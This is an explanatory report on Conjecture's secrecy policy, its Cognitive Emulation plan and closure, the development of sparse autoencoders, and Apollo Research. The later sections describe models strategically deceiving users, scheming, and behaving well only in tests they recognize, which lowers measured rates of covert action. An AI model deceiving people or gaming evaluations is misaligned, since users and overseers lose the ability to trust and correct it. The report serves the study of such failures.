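EleutherAI's members had relied on shared norms to keep dangerous ideas from spreading. Leahy thought they had done this remarkably well, but that an open server obviously limited what anyone could contain. When Conjecture launched in April 2022, it kept work private by default and reviewed it before release.

The reviewers looked for infohazards, information whose spread could cause harm. Leahy considered it "almost guaranteed" that serious alignment research would produce some. Models are often less useful because they don't reliably do what people want, so a method that fixes this can also make them more powerful. RLHF had already done this when OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

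Leahy also argued that a company can publish a private idea later but can never take back a published one. The aim was to give staff time to decide, and Leahy expected they might still publish many things.

### How the policy worked

In July 2022 Conjecture published its internal rules, partly to encourage other organizations to adopt similar ones. Every project had one of three levels:

| Level | Who could know about it | Who had to agree to move it down a level |
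|---|---|---|
| Secret | Selected individuals | Everyone on the project, and the infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Selected groups | Everyone on the project, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone, though staff should still use discretion | No one |

Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* also required each secret or private project to have an access document listing who knew about it. The list was a small security risk, but staff needed it to know with whom they could discuss the project. Ideas are harder to track than projects, so staff tried to attach each sensitive idea to a project or code repository. Leahy was the infohazard coordinator and had access to everything.

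Conjecture used a simple calculation to explain why only a few people should know a secret. If each person independently has a probability p of keeping all the company's secrets, the probability that n people all keep them is pⁿ. With p at 0.95, that probability is 77 percent for five people but only 21 percent for thirty. Even with p at 0.99, it is 74 percent for thirty people. This is a good reason to keep the group small, but the calculation covers only the risk of leaks. Secrecy also prevents colleagues who don't know about a project from spotting its mistakes.

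One reader worried that requiring everyone's agreement would slow the company down. Another pointed out that the rules covered how to handle a dangerous idea but, beyond listing five kinds, gave little help in recognizing one. Project leaders and the coordinator had to judge whether other ideas were dangerous.

### What did secrecy cost?

The policy fit poorly with Conjecture's November 2022 decision to publish unfinished results more often, because each result needed the agreement of the whole project team and of outsiders. Conjecture still published its work on singular value decomposition and sparse autoencoders within months, and one alignment researcher later wrote that it had led several independent researchers to change what they worked on.

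Secrecy also made it harder for anyone to check the company's decisions. Leahy, the chief executive and only board member, was the one person who could see every project. An employee might not know that another team's work existed, let alone whether it was speeding up AI development. The trusted outsiders were a useful check on publication, but they had no role in projects that nobody proposed to publish. Since the rules were internal, Leahy or the majority owners could presumably have changed them.

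Leahy's argument is strongest for a specific technique that a competitor could copy the next day, and weaker for a whole research plan, because outsiders help most when they find a flaw before a company has spent years on the plan. Conjecture could have shown its plans to a few trusted researchers and let them publish an assessment. Many organizations told Conjecture they supported its policy, but by mid-2023 none had publicly committed to a similar one.

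### Cognitive Emulation

By late 2022, Conjecture's leaders had concluded that most of their early research had made no meaningful progress on alignment. Leahy later argued in a talk at MIT that interpretability research would probably do more harm than good by default. The company changed its approach, and many of its interpretability researchers left afterward.

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, published on February 25, 2023, describes the new goal as "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a system is boundable if people can know its limits before they use it. Conjecture thought this would be far simpler than full alignment and a useful step toward it. It wanted to replace large models trained as a single unit with systems that reason in steps like a person's.

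Suppose a company wants AI to check its employees' travel expenses. It could give a language model the rules and a receipt and ask for a decision, but if the model wrongly rejected a claim, its explanation might have little to do with what had caused the error. A system built along Conjecture's lines might work like this instead:

1. A language model copies the date, amount and type of expense from the receipt.
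2. Ordinary code compares the amount with the limit for that type.
3. A language model judges whether the purchase fits the type.
4. Ordinary code approves the claim if it passed both checks, and otherwise sends it to a person.

An employee could find the step that went wrong and correct it. The system would also have clear limits, since its steps only allow it to approve a claim or pass it on.

*Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a summary of Leahy's essays and interviews, describes a similar design. Conjecture planned to break a task into small building blocks and combine them in one system. Each block could be a language model or ordinary software, as long as people could understand what it did and where its limits were. The company expected such a system to be worse than a leading chatbot at some creative tasks but more reliable at carrying out a fixed sequence of steps.

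The expenses example is an easy case, because someone has already written down the rules. Nobody can list the steps by which a scientist comes up with a new theory, so it is unclear how Conjecture could have built a system that does this from understandable parts. Even in the expenses example, steps 1 and 3 depend on a language model that nobody fully understands. Dividing up the task limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't explain why the model made it. Each step would also have to be very reliable. If ten steps each work 95 percent of the time, all ten work only about 60 percent of the time.

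Leahy also acknowledged that a bounded system would do what its user asked, including something harmful, and that people could make it dangerous by removing its limits or running it in an open-ended loop. Conjecture was trying to solve control first and leave the harder problem of alignment for later.

### Why did critics find it vague?

Conjecture said it withheld most of the technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. Readers therefore knew the company's goal but little about how it planned to reach it. One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* disliked the post because it gave too little detail to evaluate the proposal and skipped most of the questions that would decide whether it could work, but was still glad that Conjecture had posted it. Another had to guess at the design and took it to mean small, independent AIs made of several components.

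Readers also discussed whether this kind of AI could compete with ordinary models. One compared it to the race to sequence the human genome, in which a rival group started about seven years late with a different technology and finished at about the same time. This shows that a late starter can catch up, but the rival group had a faster method, and Conjecture had not shown that it had one.

Conjecture's product, Tactics, offered a way to program with language models that let users review every step. On its *Product* page, Conjecture calls Tactics "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" and advertises for partners. Its *Cognitive Emulation* page promises customers workflows in plain language that they can read and edit. That is a sensible way to build business software, but it is far less than a method for controlling an AI as capable as a person. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* describes Cognitive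 Emulation as a research program, not a validated safe design.

Conjecture also continued to train its own language models. Conjecture's *Our Story* compares language models to engines and says that the company is building the airplane. It says the Wright brothers succeeded because they learned to control a glider before they worried about power. Conjecture expected businesses to want control over AI too, since many were looking for models that behaved predictably.

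### The roadmap for 2025

On December 2, 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software. Leahy and his co-authors argued that because developers grow neural networks from data instead of writing their behavior line by line, they can't explain the resulting programs. They wanted to bring back ordinary software engineering, in which developers write down what each part should do, keep the parts separate and test them. They treated mathematical guarantees of safety as a distant possibility.

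The subtitle also mentions "cognitive provenance", which seems to mean tracing a system's conclusion back through the reasoning that produced it. Leahy had already described this as a goal of Cognitive Emulation, whose users would get an explanation they could check against what the system had done.

The roadmap made the plan easier to understand by relating it to practices programmers already use. But those practices require a precise description of what a program should do, and people often use language models for tasks they can't describe precisely. The roadmap also criticized the wider industry, using the term "algorithmic cancer" for AI-generated content and recommendation systems that crowd out useful work by people.

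### The critique of June 2023

In June 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where many AI safety researchers and funders discuss their work. The critics had sent the company a draft and published its leaders' reply in full. The leaders called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line, but offered to debate any part of their strategy in public.

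**Research quality.** The critics thought that Conjecture's public research, taken together, fell short of the standard of a workshop paper. They complained that its posts presented isolated observations, often without stating how confident the researchers were, and seemed to include only favorable evidence. Conjecture's leaders agreed that the research had been weak and noted that they had already said so publicly, but they objected that the critics had ignored the company's current direction, Cognitive Emulation. The critics answered that Conjecture had published too little about it for them to assess.

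One reader thought it unfair to criticize the posts for not meeting the standard of a conference paper, because Conjecture had not been aiming for that and had presented much of the work as preliminary results from projects lasting about two weeks. The critics replied that $10 million and a team of twenty was a lot to devote to speculation alone. In hindsight, their verdict on the research looks too harsh, given how widely researchers came to use sparse autoencoders. Their complaint about evidence was fairer. For example, they pointed out that "Simulators" ended with speculative claims that it stated fairly confidently but did not support with rigorous argument or experiments.

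The critics, citing unnamed people, reported that Conjecture had given investors the impression that it was mainly a product company while telling alignment funders that it was mainly a research group. They also reported that it had overstated its standing among safety researchers to governments. Conjecture's leaders replied that they could not respond properly to claims about private conversations without the details, which the critics had left out. They believed that most of the critique came from confidential discussions with funders in August 2022, and offered to publish those discussions if the other participants agreed. The critics said that over 90 percent of the critique rested on public information and their own views, and that their reports about what Conjecture told investors, funders and governments came from other sources.

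Nobody outside those conversations can tell who was right. One reader had heard from current and former employees that Leahy was very direct with investors about wanting to reduce the risk of human extinction. Conjecture's public descriptions mentioned both its safety and commercial aims. On Wellfound, a job site for startups, it told applicants that it did alignment research and developed "powerful commercial products". But it could still have emphasized different aims to different people.

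**Commercial pressure.** The critics doubted that Conjecture could satisfy its investors without giving up its mission. If Conjecture found a successful product, a competitor could copy it using a better language model. Conjecture would then have to train more powerful models itself or pay a company that did. The founders held most of the votes, but the critics wanted a stronger safeguard, such as a rule transferring voting control to an outside board once the company passed a certain size.

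Conjecture's leaders didn't respond to that proposal. They argued that the critics were worried about the wrong companies, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence by choice, not because investors demanded it, and that people who wanted to stop the race should push for a ban. The critics replied that problems at other companies did not remove their concerns about Conjecture. They were right, since a company's leaders can sincerely oppose the race and still run short of money.

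After readers objected, the critics softened their advice against working at Conjecture. They instead generally recommended most other safety organizations over it, but added that the company might suit someone who believed in Cognitive Emulation and could work without much guidance.

### Why it closed

In 2022 the founders expected products to pay for research without taking researchers away from it. They planned to sell software built on the company's own models, and thought separate teams could develop it largely without help from the machine learning engineers. By mid-2023 Conjecture had released Verbalize, a speech-to-text program, in a market that already had several competitors. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products. They also reported that an attempt to raise money from investors sympathetic to alignment had largely failed, so the company's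 money problems probably began well before its last year.

In March 2026 Leahy published *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, an essay announcing that the project was ending. According to the summary *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, he recalled founding the company partly because EleutherAI's volunteers could not sustain long-term safety research, and wrote that it had ended after turning to products in 2025. The summary attributes that turn to limited funding and commercial competition. The critics had been right about commercial pressure, but they had expected Conjecture to respond by training ever larger models and joining the AI race.

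This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one founder. Black and Alfour do not seem to have published their own accounts of the closing, so it is hard to tell whether better funding would have saved Cognitive Emulation or only given it more time. Leahy also wrote that technology had advanced faster than the institutions that should govern it. Leahy, previously an adviser to ControlAI, then became US director of the nonprofit, which campaigns against developing superintelligence.

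## How did sparse autoencoders spread between these groups?

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool for breaking a model's activations into simpler parts, passed from Conjecture to researchers on EleutherAI's server through a public report and a shared supervisor. Anthropic was already working on the same problem and published its own version in October 2023. OpenAI then scaled the method up to GPT-4, and EleutherAI released free software for it. Some of the people who introduced SAEs later found serious faults in them. Many researchers had given up studying single neurons in favor of SAEs, but by late 2026 some thought neurons were much easier to understand than the field had believed.

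### More features than neurons

In a small language model that Anthropic studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and often attribute them to superposition.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the model has to store three features in it. It could give each feature its own direction:

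- legal terms: (1, 0)
- apostrophes: (0, 1)
- closing parentheses: (−0.6, −0.8)

If the model detects a closing parenthesis with a strength of 5, the activation is (−3, −4). We can find which features are present by taking the dot product of the activation with each feature's direction and counting negative results as zero. This correctly gives 0 for legal terms, 0 for apostrophes and 5 for parentheses. But neither number in the activation has a meaning of its own, because each depends on two features.

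The calculation goes wrong when overlapping features are active together. If legal terms and parentheses both have a strength of 5, the activation is (2, −4), and the dot products give each a strength of only 2. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning only a few are active at a time. Anthropic researchers showed in 2022 that superposition can arise during training when the useful features in the data are sparse.

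### How an SAE finds the directions

In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. An SAE is a small network that learns them from a large collection of activations. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)
x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths, c. ReLU sets negative strengths to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the directions f₁, f₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Training adjusts M, b and the directions to minimize

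loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total strength of the features. The penalty matters because a large dictionary can rebuild the same activation in many ways, most of them meaningless.

If the activation is again (−3, −4) and α is 0.1, a dictionary that contains the parentheses direction can rebuild it with a single strength of 5, so the loss is 0.5. A dictionary that has (−1, 0) and (0, −1) instead needs strengths of 3 and 4, so the loss is 0.7. Both reconstructions are perfect, but training favors the first dictionary, which uses the same direction as the model.

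### From Conjecture to a Discord channel

Finding sparse directions like this is a form of dictionary learning, which neuroscientists had used since the 1990s to study vision. Another team had applied it to a language model in 2021, and Anthropic had suggested it in 2022 as one way to deal with superposition. That December, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested one of the simplest versions at Conjecture. They used artificial data, so that they could compare the SAE's answers with the truth:

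1. They chose random directions as the true features, twice as many as an activation had numbers.
2. They made artificial activations by adding up a few of these directions at a time. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together.
3. They trained an SAE on the activations without giving it the directions.
4. For each true direction, they found the most similar one in the SAE's dictionary, then averaged the similarities.

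With a suitable penalty, the SAE recovered nearly all the true features. This worked across an almost tenfold range of penalties and with up to eight times as many dictionary directions as true features. The team had half expected the SAE to rebuild the activations well from the wrong directions, which it did when the penalty was too small.

The method did not work nearly as well on a small language model that the team had trained on the Wikipedia part of the Pile. The true features were unknown, so the researchers relied on indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same features. Often they didn't. The team also very tentatively estimated that a model with 256 numbers per activation stored over 100,000 features, and warned that finding them might cost more than training the model. Sharkey later regretted giving the figure because many readers took it too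 seriously, and also strongly suspected that the SAEs had needed more training.

Conjecture published the report unfinished so that others could start building on it. It didn't include the code, so Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and others wrote their own and made it public. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) applied the method to Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. Sharkey, who had left Conjecture for Apollo Research, supervised the project.

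Three of the paper's five authors gave EleutherAI as an affiliation. In July, Riggs had reported early results in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* and thanked EleutherAI for hosting the team's discussions. In *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work*, posted in September, Riggs invited other researchers to join them in a channel on the server, and at least one reader replied that they would.

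EleutherAI also contributed the models, the text and computing power from CoreWeave. Nora Belrose advised on the experiments, and Biderman, Gao and Huebner commented on drafts. But the method came from Conjecture's report, and the Long Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and the MATS program supported individual authors. The computing power was probably the easiest part to replace, since one training run took less than an hour on a single GPU. Pythia and experienced people willing to answer questions in public would have been harder to replace.

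Sharkey recalls that Riggs, while working on the Pythia paper, noticed a mistake in Sharkey's work. Sharkey had divided the sparsity penalty by the number of directions in the dictionary, which made the penalty too weak for large dictionaries and made good settings harder to find.

### What did the Pythia experiments find?

To check whether the features made sense, Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each one and GPT-3.5 test the description by simulation. A perfect score was 1. On average, SAE features scored much higher than individual numbers in the activations and than directions from older methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. Scores also varied a lot between features. Among the first five in one dictionary, a feature for words with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms 0.19 and a vague one about "actions" −0.11.

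They also tested whether the features affected the model's answers. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". The team ran the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied features from that run into the original one until the predictions matched. They needed to copy fewer SAE features than directions from principal component analysis, a standard older method. In another test, removing a feature for apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to write "s" next, as in "let's".

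The SAEs lost a lot of information, however. When the team replaced the activations at one layer of the smaller model with the SAE's reconstructions, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, so the model became as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. The team also found no natural stopping point as they varied the penalty, which suggested there might be no single correct dictionary.

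Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) presented the paper at ICLR, and EleutherAI lists it among its own publications.

### What did Anthropic take from others?

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues published Anthropic's version, *Towards Monosemanticity*, on October 4, 2023. They studied a single-layer language model. In most language models, each layer combines attention with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and contains the neurons.

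| | Conjecture, 2022 | Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Six layers, trained by the team | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | One layer, trained by the team |
| Text | Wikipedia part of the Pile | The Pile | The Pile |
| Activations studied | MLP neurons | Mainly those passed between layers | MLP neurons |

All three teams used EleutherAI's dataset. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their simple SAE was similar to Sharkey's. But they wrote that the work that led to Cunningham's paper had "independently investigated" the method in response to Anthropic's 2022 paper on superposition.

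The groups did their experiments separately, but their work was not entirely independent, because they knew about each other's ideas long before either published good results on a language model. Conjecture thanked Trenton Bricken, later the first author of Anthropic's paper, for comments on its report, which discusses a 2022 paper by Bricken about a related kind of autoencoder. Sharkey estimated that Conjecture's report had sped up Anthropic's line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months. He had reason to give a larger estimate, but this one seems about right, since Anthropic had already proposed dictionary learning and had the staff to try it.

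Anthropic's team also contributed a good deal of its own. It trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, compared with at most 50 million for each of Cunningham's, and found that more data made the features clearer. It also developed a way to reset dictionary features that had stopped activating. Its largest dictionary had 131,072 features for a layer with 512 neurons.

The team also tested an alternative that had looked "increasingly attractive" to Conjecture, which was to build models without superposition in the first place. Bricken and colleagues concluded that this wouldn't make neurons easy to understand, and gave a simple example. Suppose a model has one neuron, which can only be on or off, and has to predict which of four equally likely tokens, A, B, C or D, comes next:

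- If the neuron turns on only for A, the model gets A right but has to guess among the other three. Its average loss is ¾ × log 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

The second neuron has two unrelated meanings, but training favors it because its loss is lower. A network can therefore have polysemantic neurons without superposition.

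### Larger models and open software

Anthropic soon moved on to commercial models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet. Cunningham had joined Anthropic by then and was a co-author. Goodfire, an interpretability company that used SAEs on Meta's Llama 3, cited Sharkey's report along with Cunningham's paper and Anthropic's.

By this time, researchers had noticed a flaw in the sparsity penalty. A reader of Conjecture's report gave a simple example. An SAE has one feature and must rebuild the number 2. If its loss is the squared error plus the strength c, it has to minimize

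(2 − c)² + c

The correct answer, c = 2, gives a loss of 2. But c = 1.5 gives a loss of 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, so training settles on 1.5. The penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate how strong features are.

In June 2024, Leo Gao and others at OpenAI used a different rule, called TopK, to avoid this. The SAE keeps only the k strongest features and sets the others to zero, which replaces the penalty on active features. If the strengths are 0.3, 4, 0.1 and 2 and k is 2, it keeps the 4 and the 2. Without the penalty, training only reduces the reconstruction error, so nothing pushes the remaining strengths down. Gao's team used TopK to train an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

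EleutherAI then released Sparsify, a package for training SAEs with the TopK rule on open models. According to the instructions copied by Ecosyste.ms, one command trains SAEs for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on a machine with eight GPUs. In the same instructions, EleutherAI lists missing features and invites volunteers to work on them in the SAE channel of its server. An EleutherAI co-founder had improved the method at OpenAI, which kept its best models closed, but EleutherAI's programmers could use the improvement because OpenAI had published it.

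### Why did researchers begin to doubt SAEs?

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had reasoned that there are many possible wrong dictionaries and only one right one, so a feature found by two SAEs was probably real. Riggs had used this test in July 2023 but noticed that one dictionary contained seemingly meaningful features that another lacked.

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI measured how large this problem was. They trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting weights. The SAEs shared only about 30 percent of their features. An SAE therefore gives one possible description of an activation, and a researcher who finds no feature for deception can't conclude that the model doesn't represent deception. Paulo later asked participants in EleutherAI's summer program to re-examine this result.

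SAE features can also look meaningful when the model has learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compared trained models with randomly initialized ones. An automatic labeling program gave similar scores to SAE features from both, and other standard measures of SAE quality were broadly similar too. Random models still process real text, so a feature can respond to a particular word even if the model was never trained. A good label is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

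The loss of information that Cunningham and colleagues had noticed remained a problem in better SAEs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading SAE at one layer usually made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He said papers tended to hide this by reporting the change in loss on an ordinary scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model's loss take by far the most computing power. Gao and Neel Nanda basically agreed, though Nanda said that it was hard to convert a loss into computing power accurately, and guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

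In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published negative results of its own. It had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and ordinary linear probes worked better than classifiers based on SAE features, especially on kinds of requests that weren't in the training data. The team decided to make SAEs a lower priority. This was a fair test of whether SAEs help with a practical task, but it favored probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labeled examples. SAEs are more useful for finding things that nobody has thought to look for.

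### Decomposing the weights instead

Sharkey listed several weaknesses of SAEs after the first papers came out. An SAE finds directions that are easy to separate, but these may not be the ones the model uses, and they are probably too narrow. An SAE also doesn't explain how one feature leads to another.

At Apollo Research, Sharkey, Braun, Bushnaq and others responded in January 2025 with a method called parameter decomposition. It splits up the model's weights instead of its activations:

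W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Each piece P is supposed to carry out one part of the model's calculation. Training optimizes for pieces that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with the model needing only a few of them for any one input.

For example, suppose a layer takes two numbers, x and y, and returns (3x + y, 2y). It could be split into one piece that returns (3x, 0) and another that returns (y, 2y). If most inputs contain only x or only y, one piece is usually enough to compute the output. For the input (2, 0), the first piece returns (6, 0), which is the full answer, and the second returns (0, 0).

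Singular value decomposition, which Millidge and Black had used at Conjecture, would also split this layer into two pieces. But its output patterns have to be at right angles, and (3, 0) and (1, 2) are not. So it would produce different pieces, and both would be active for (2, 0). Parameter decomposition doesn't require right angles, and it can also find more pieces than a matrix has dimensions.

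The researchers first tested parameter decomposition on very small networks where they already knew the right answer, much as Sharkey and Braun had tested SAEs on artificial data in 2022. The method needs a lot of computing power, and a simpler version followed in June 2025. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of Goodfire predicted that researchers would need several tools and would use parameter decomposition mainly for attention. He thought the MLPs were already fairly easy to study.

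### Back to single neurons

That view of MLPs became much more common in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that MLP neurons describe a model's calculations as sparsely as SAE features do. Researchers could use the model's own neurons to trace how it reached an answer, without first training an SAE.

In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) went further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the most famous polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had helped create that explanation. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found what looked like a car feature spreading into unrelated dog neurons in InceptionV1, the image classifier that Conjecture later used to test polytopes. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron recombines the car feature.

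Cammarata blames most of InceptionV1's confusing neurons on its old design. After retraining the model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design improvements, Cammarata found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Many other neurons seem to have several meanings because their original meaning has broadened. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

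Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough to ignore. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that followed in November, studied a different Qwen model, with 35 billion parameters. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Written descriptions of neurons also predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which is usually easy to rule out.

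The choice of model may partly explain the low number of neurons needed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9 percent limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has many more neurons, so it still needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A person trying to follow its calculation would have more to read, even if each neuron were clear.

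Later that month, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported similar findings from Anthropic's fellowship program in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

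This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could add one concept at one time and an unrelated one at another and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test. They also addressed an objection based partly on EleutherAI's tuned lens, which had suggested that models store information differently at different layers. They found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers may be able to compare neurons in different parts of a model.

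*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then tested neurons for safety work. The selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples, much like DeepMind's result with SAEs. But the neurons worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behavior, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

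Researchers still develop and use SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included a new type of SAE from its fellowship program, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), a critical survey, cites recent papers that use SAEs to filter training data and improve search. The new results on neurons also cover only the MLPs. The activations that pass between layers, which Cunningham and colleagues mainly studied, have no neurons, and in Pythia the individual numbers in them were no easier to interpret than random directions. Researchers who want to interpret those activations still need an SAE or something like it.

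## Are Apollo Research and ControlAI offshoots of Conjecture?

ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to ban superintelligent AI, is an offshoot of Conjecture. Its founder came from the company, and two of Conjecture's founders campaigned alongside it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is less clearly one. Three of its eight initial members had done research with Conjecture, and two of them stayed at Apollo to work on interpretability, but its chief executive, its funding and the testing it became known for came from elsewhere.

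An organization counts as an offshoot if its founders or early staff came largely from an earlier organization, even if they abandoned that organization's ideas.

### Who started Apollo?

Apollo Research (2023) announced its launch in London on May 29, 2023. In a longer version posted on a forum, it named eight starting members.

| Member | First role at Apollo | Known link to Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
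| Marius Hobbhahn | Director and chief executive | None |
| Lee Sharkey | Research and strategy lead | Research engineer |
| Dan Braun | Lead engineer | Co-wrote its report on sparse autoencoders |
| Beren Millidge | Not given | Co-wrote that report and its work on model weights |
| Chris Akin | Chief operating officer | None |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Research scientist | None |
| Mikita Balesni | Research scientist | None |
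| Jérémy Scheurer | Research scientist | None |

Sharkey has the firmest link to Conjecture, since Sharkey's profile at the MATS program lists the job there. Braun and Millidge clearly did research with the company, but a shared byline doesn't prove that it employed them. Millidge hardly counts as early staff at Apollo, because Apollo soon added a note that Millidge had left on good terms for something else. Hobbhahn's CV lists a doctorate in machine learning at Tübingen and a part-time fellowship at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, up to Apollo's founding.

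Three out of eight is too few to justify "largely", but the three were not spread evenly across Apollo's work. When Apollo Research advertised its first jobs later in 2023, Bushnaq and Braun were leading the interpretability work with advice from Sharkey, while Balesni and Scheurer were leading the behavioral tests with advice from Hobbhahn. Both of the remaining members with a link to Conjecture were on the interpretability side, so it would be fair to call that half of Apollo an offshoot of Conjecture.

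Apollo and Conjecture had different funders. Conjecture started with venture capital, while Apollo started with donations through Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that acted as its legal and financial sponsor. Apollo estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year, and in June the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $1,535,480 for its startup costs, according to Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* (2023).

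Apollo's founders had considered selling audits or interpretability tools, but they were unsure whether a business could fully serve the aim of reducing catastrophic risk and said they would prefer philanthropic or public funding. They changed their minds as demand for their work grew. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public mission alongside profit. A separate team would build products, beginning with software that monitors AI agents. This is closer to Conjecture's approach in 2022, when it hoped products would pay for research, but Apollo already had customers for its expertise when it made the change.

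### Why did Apollo want two kinds of test?

Apollo's first plan focused on the danger that a model might hide that its aims differ from its developers'. Auditors can test for this by observing the model's behavior in many situations, but Apollo expected such tests to fail eventually because a capable enough model could fool all of them. Auditors would then have to look inside the model as well.

In 2023 nobody could yet use interpretability effectively on the most advanced models, so Apollo ran two programs side by side and intended to join them later.

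The team was working on a new interpretability method and continuing an existing one for dealing with superposition. The existing one was probably the sparse autoencoder, since Sharkey was supervising the experiments on Pythia around this time. The team also wanted to test the tools, for instance by checking whether they could find a backdoor or recover a known algorithm from a network's weights.

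On the behavioral side, Apollo split deception into ingredients it could measure separately:

- whether a model has goals of its own
- whether it can reason about means to an end
- whether it has situational awareness, meaning that it knows what it is and what is happening to it

Apollo compared this to noticing that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but can't build one. The approach is safer than creating a deceptive model to study, and it may give some warning as models improve. But it is better at ruling out deception than at finding it, because a model that lacks one of the ingredients is unlikely to plan a deception, while a model that has all of them may still be honest.

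ARC Evals, now called METR, was already testing models for a wider range of dangerous abilities, mostly by examining their behavior. Apollo thought its narrower, deeper program would complement that work. It also wanted to audit AI companies' models from the outside, and promised that if its tools proved inadequate, it would say so publicly and argue against releasing potentially dangerous models. Conjecture's research on superposition informed one half of this plan, but the auditing half owed little to Conjecture, whose published work had mostly been about understanding models in general.

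The behavioral tests soon drew more attention. For the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo built a demonstration in which a language model under pressure strategically deceived its users. By its first anniversary, Apollo had also written three interpretability papers, including one on a better way to train sparse autoencoders (Apollo Research, 2024). Later in 2024, it reported that, at least in controlled settings, leading models could scheme, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

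### Can training stop a model from scheming?

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI examined how well OpenAI's training methods reduced scheming. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo stress-tested the methods so that OpenAI would not be the only judge of its own work.

It is natural to judge such training by how often a model acts covertly before and after it. But a fall in that rate has two possible explanations. Let r be how often a model acts covertly when it doesn't realize that it is in a test, and q the share of tests it recognizes. If it always behaves well in the tests it recognizes, then

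measured rate = r(1 − q)

In a hypothetical example, a model with r at 20 percent that recognizes half of its tests will act covertly in 10 percent of them. Training that lowers r to 2 percent brings the measured rate down to 1 percent, which is what the developer wants. But the measured rate also falls to 1 percent if r stays at 20 percent and the model learns to recognize 95 percent of its tests. The model would then be just as likely as before to act covertly when it thought nobody was checking.

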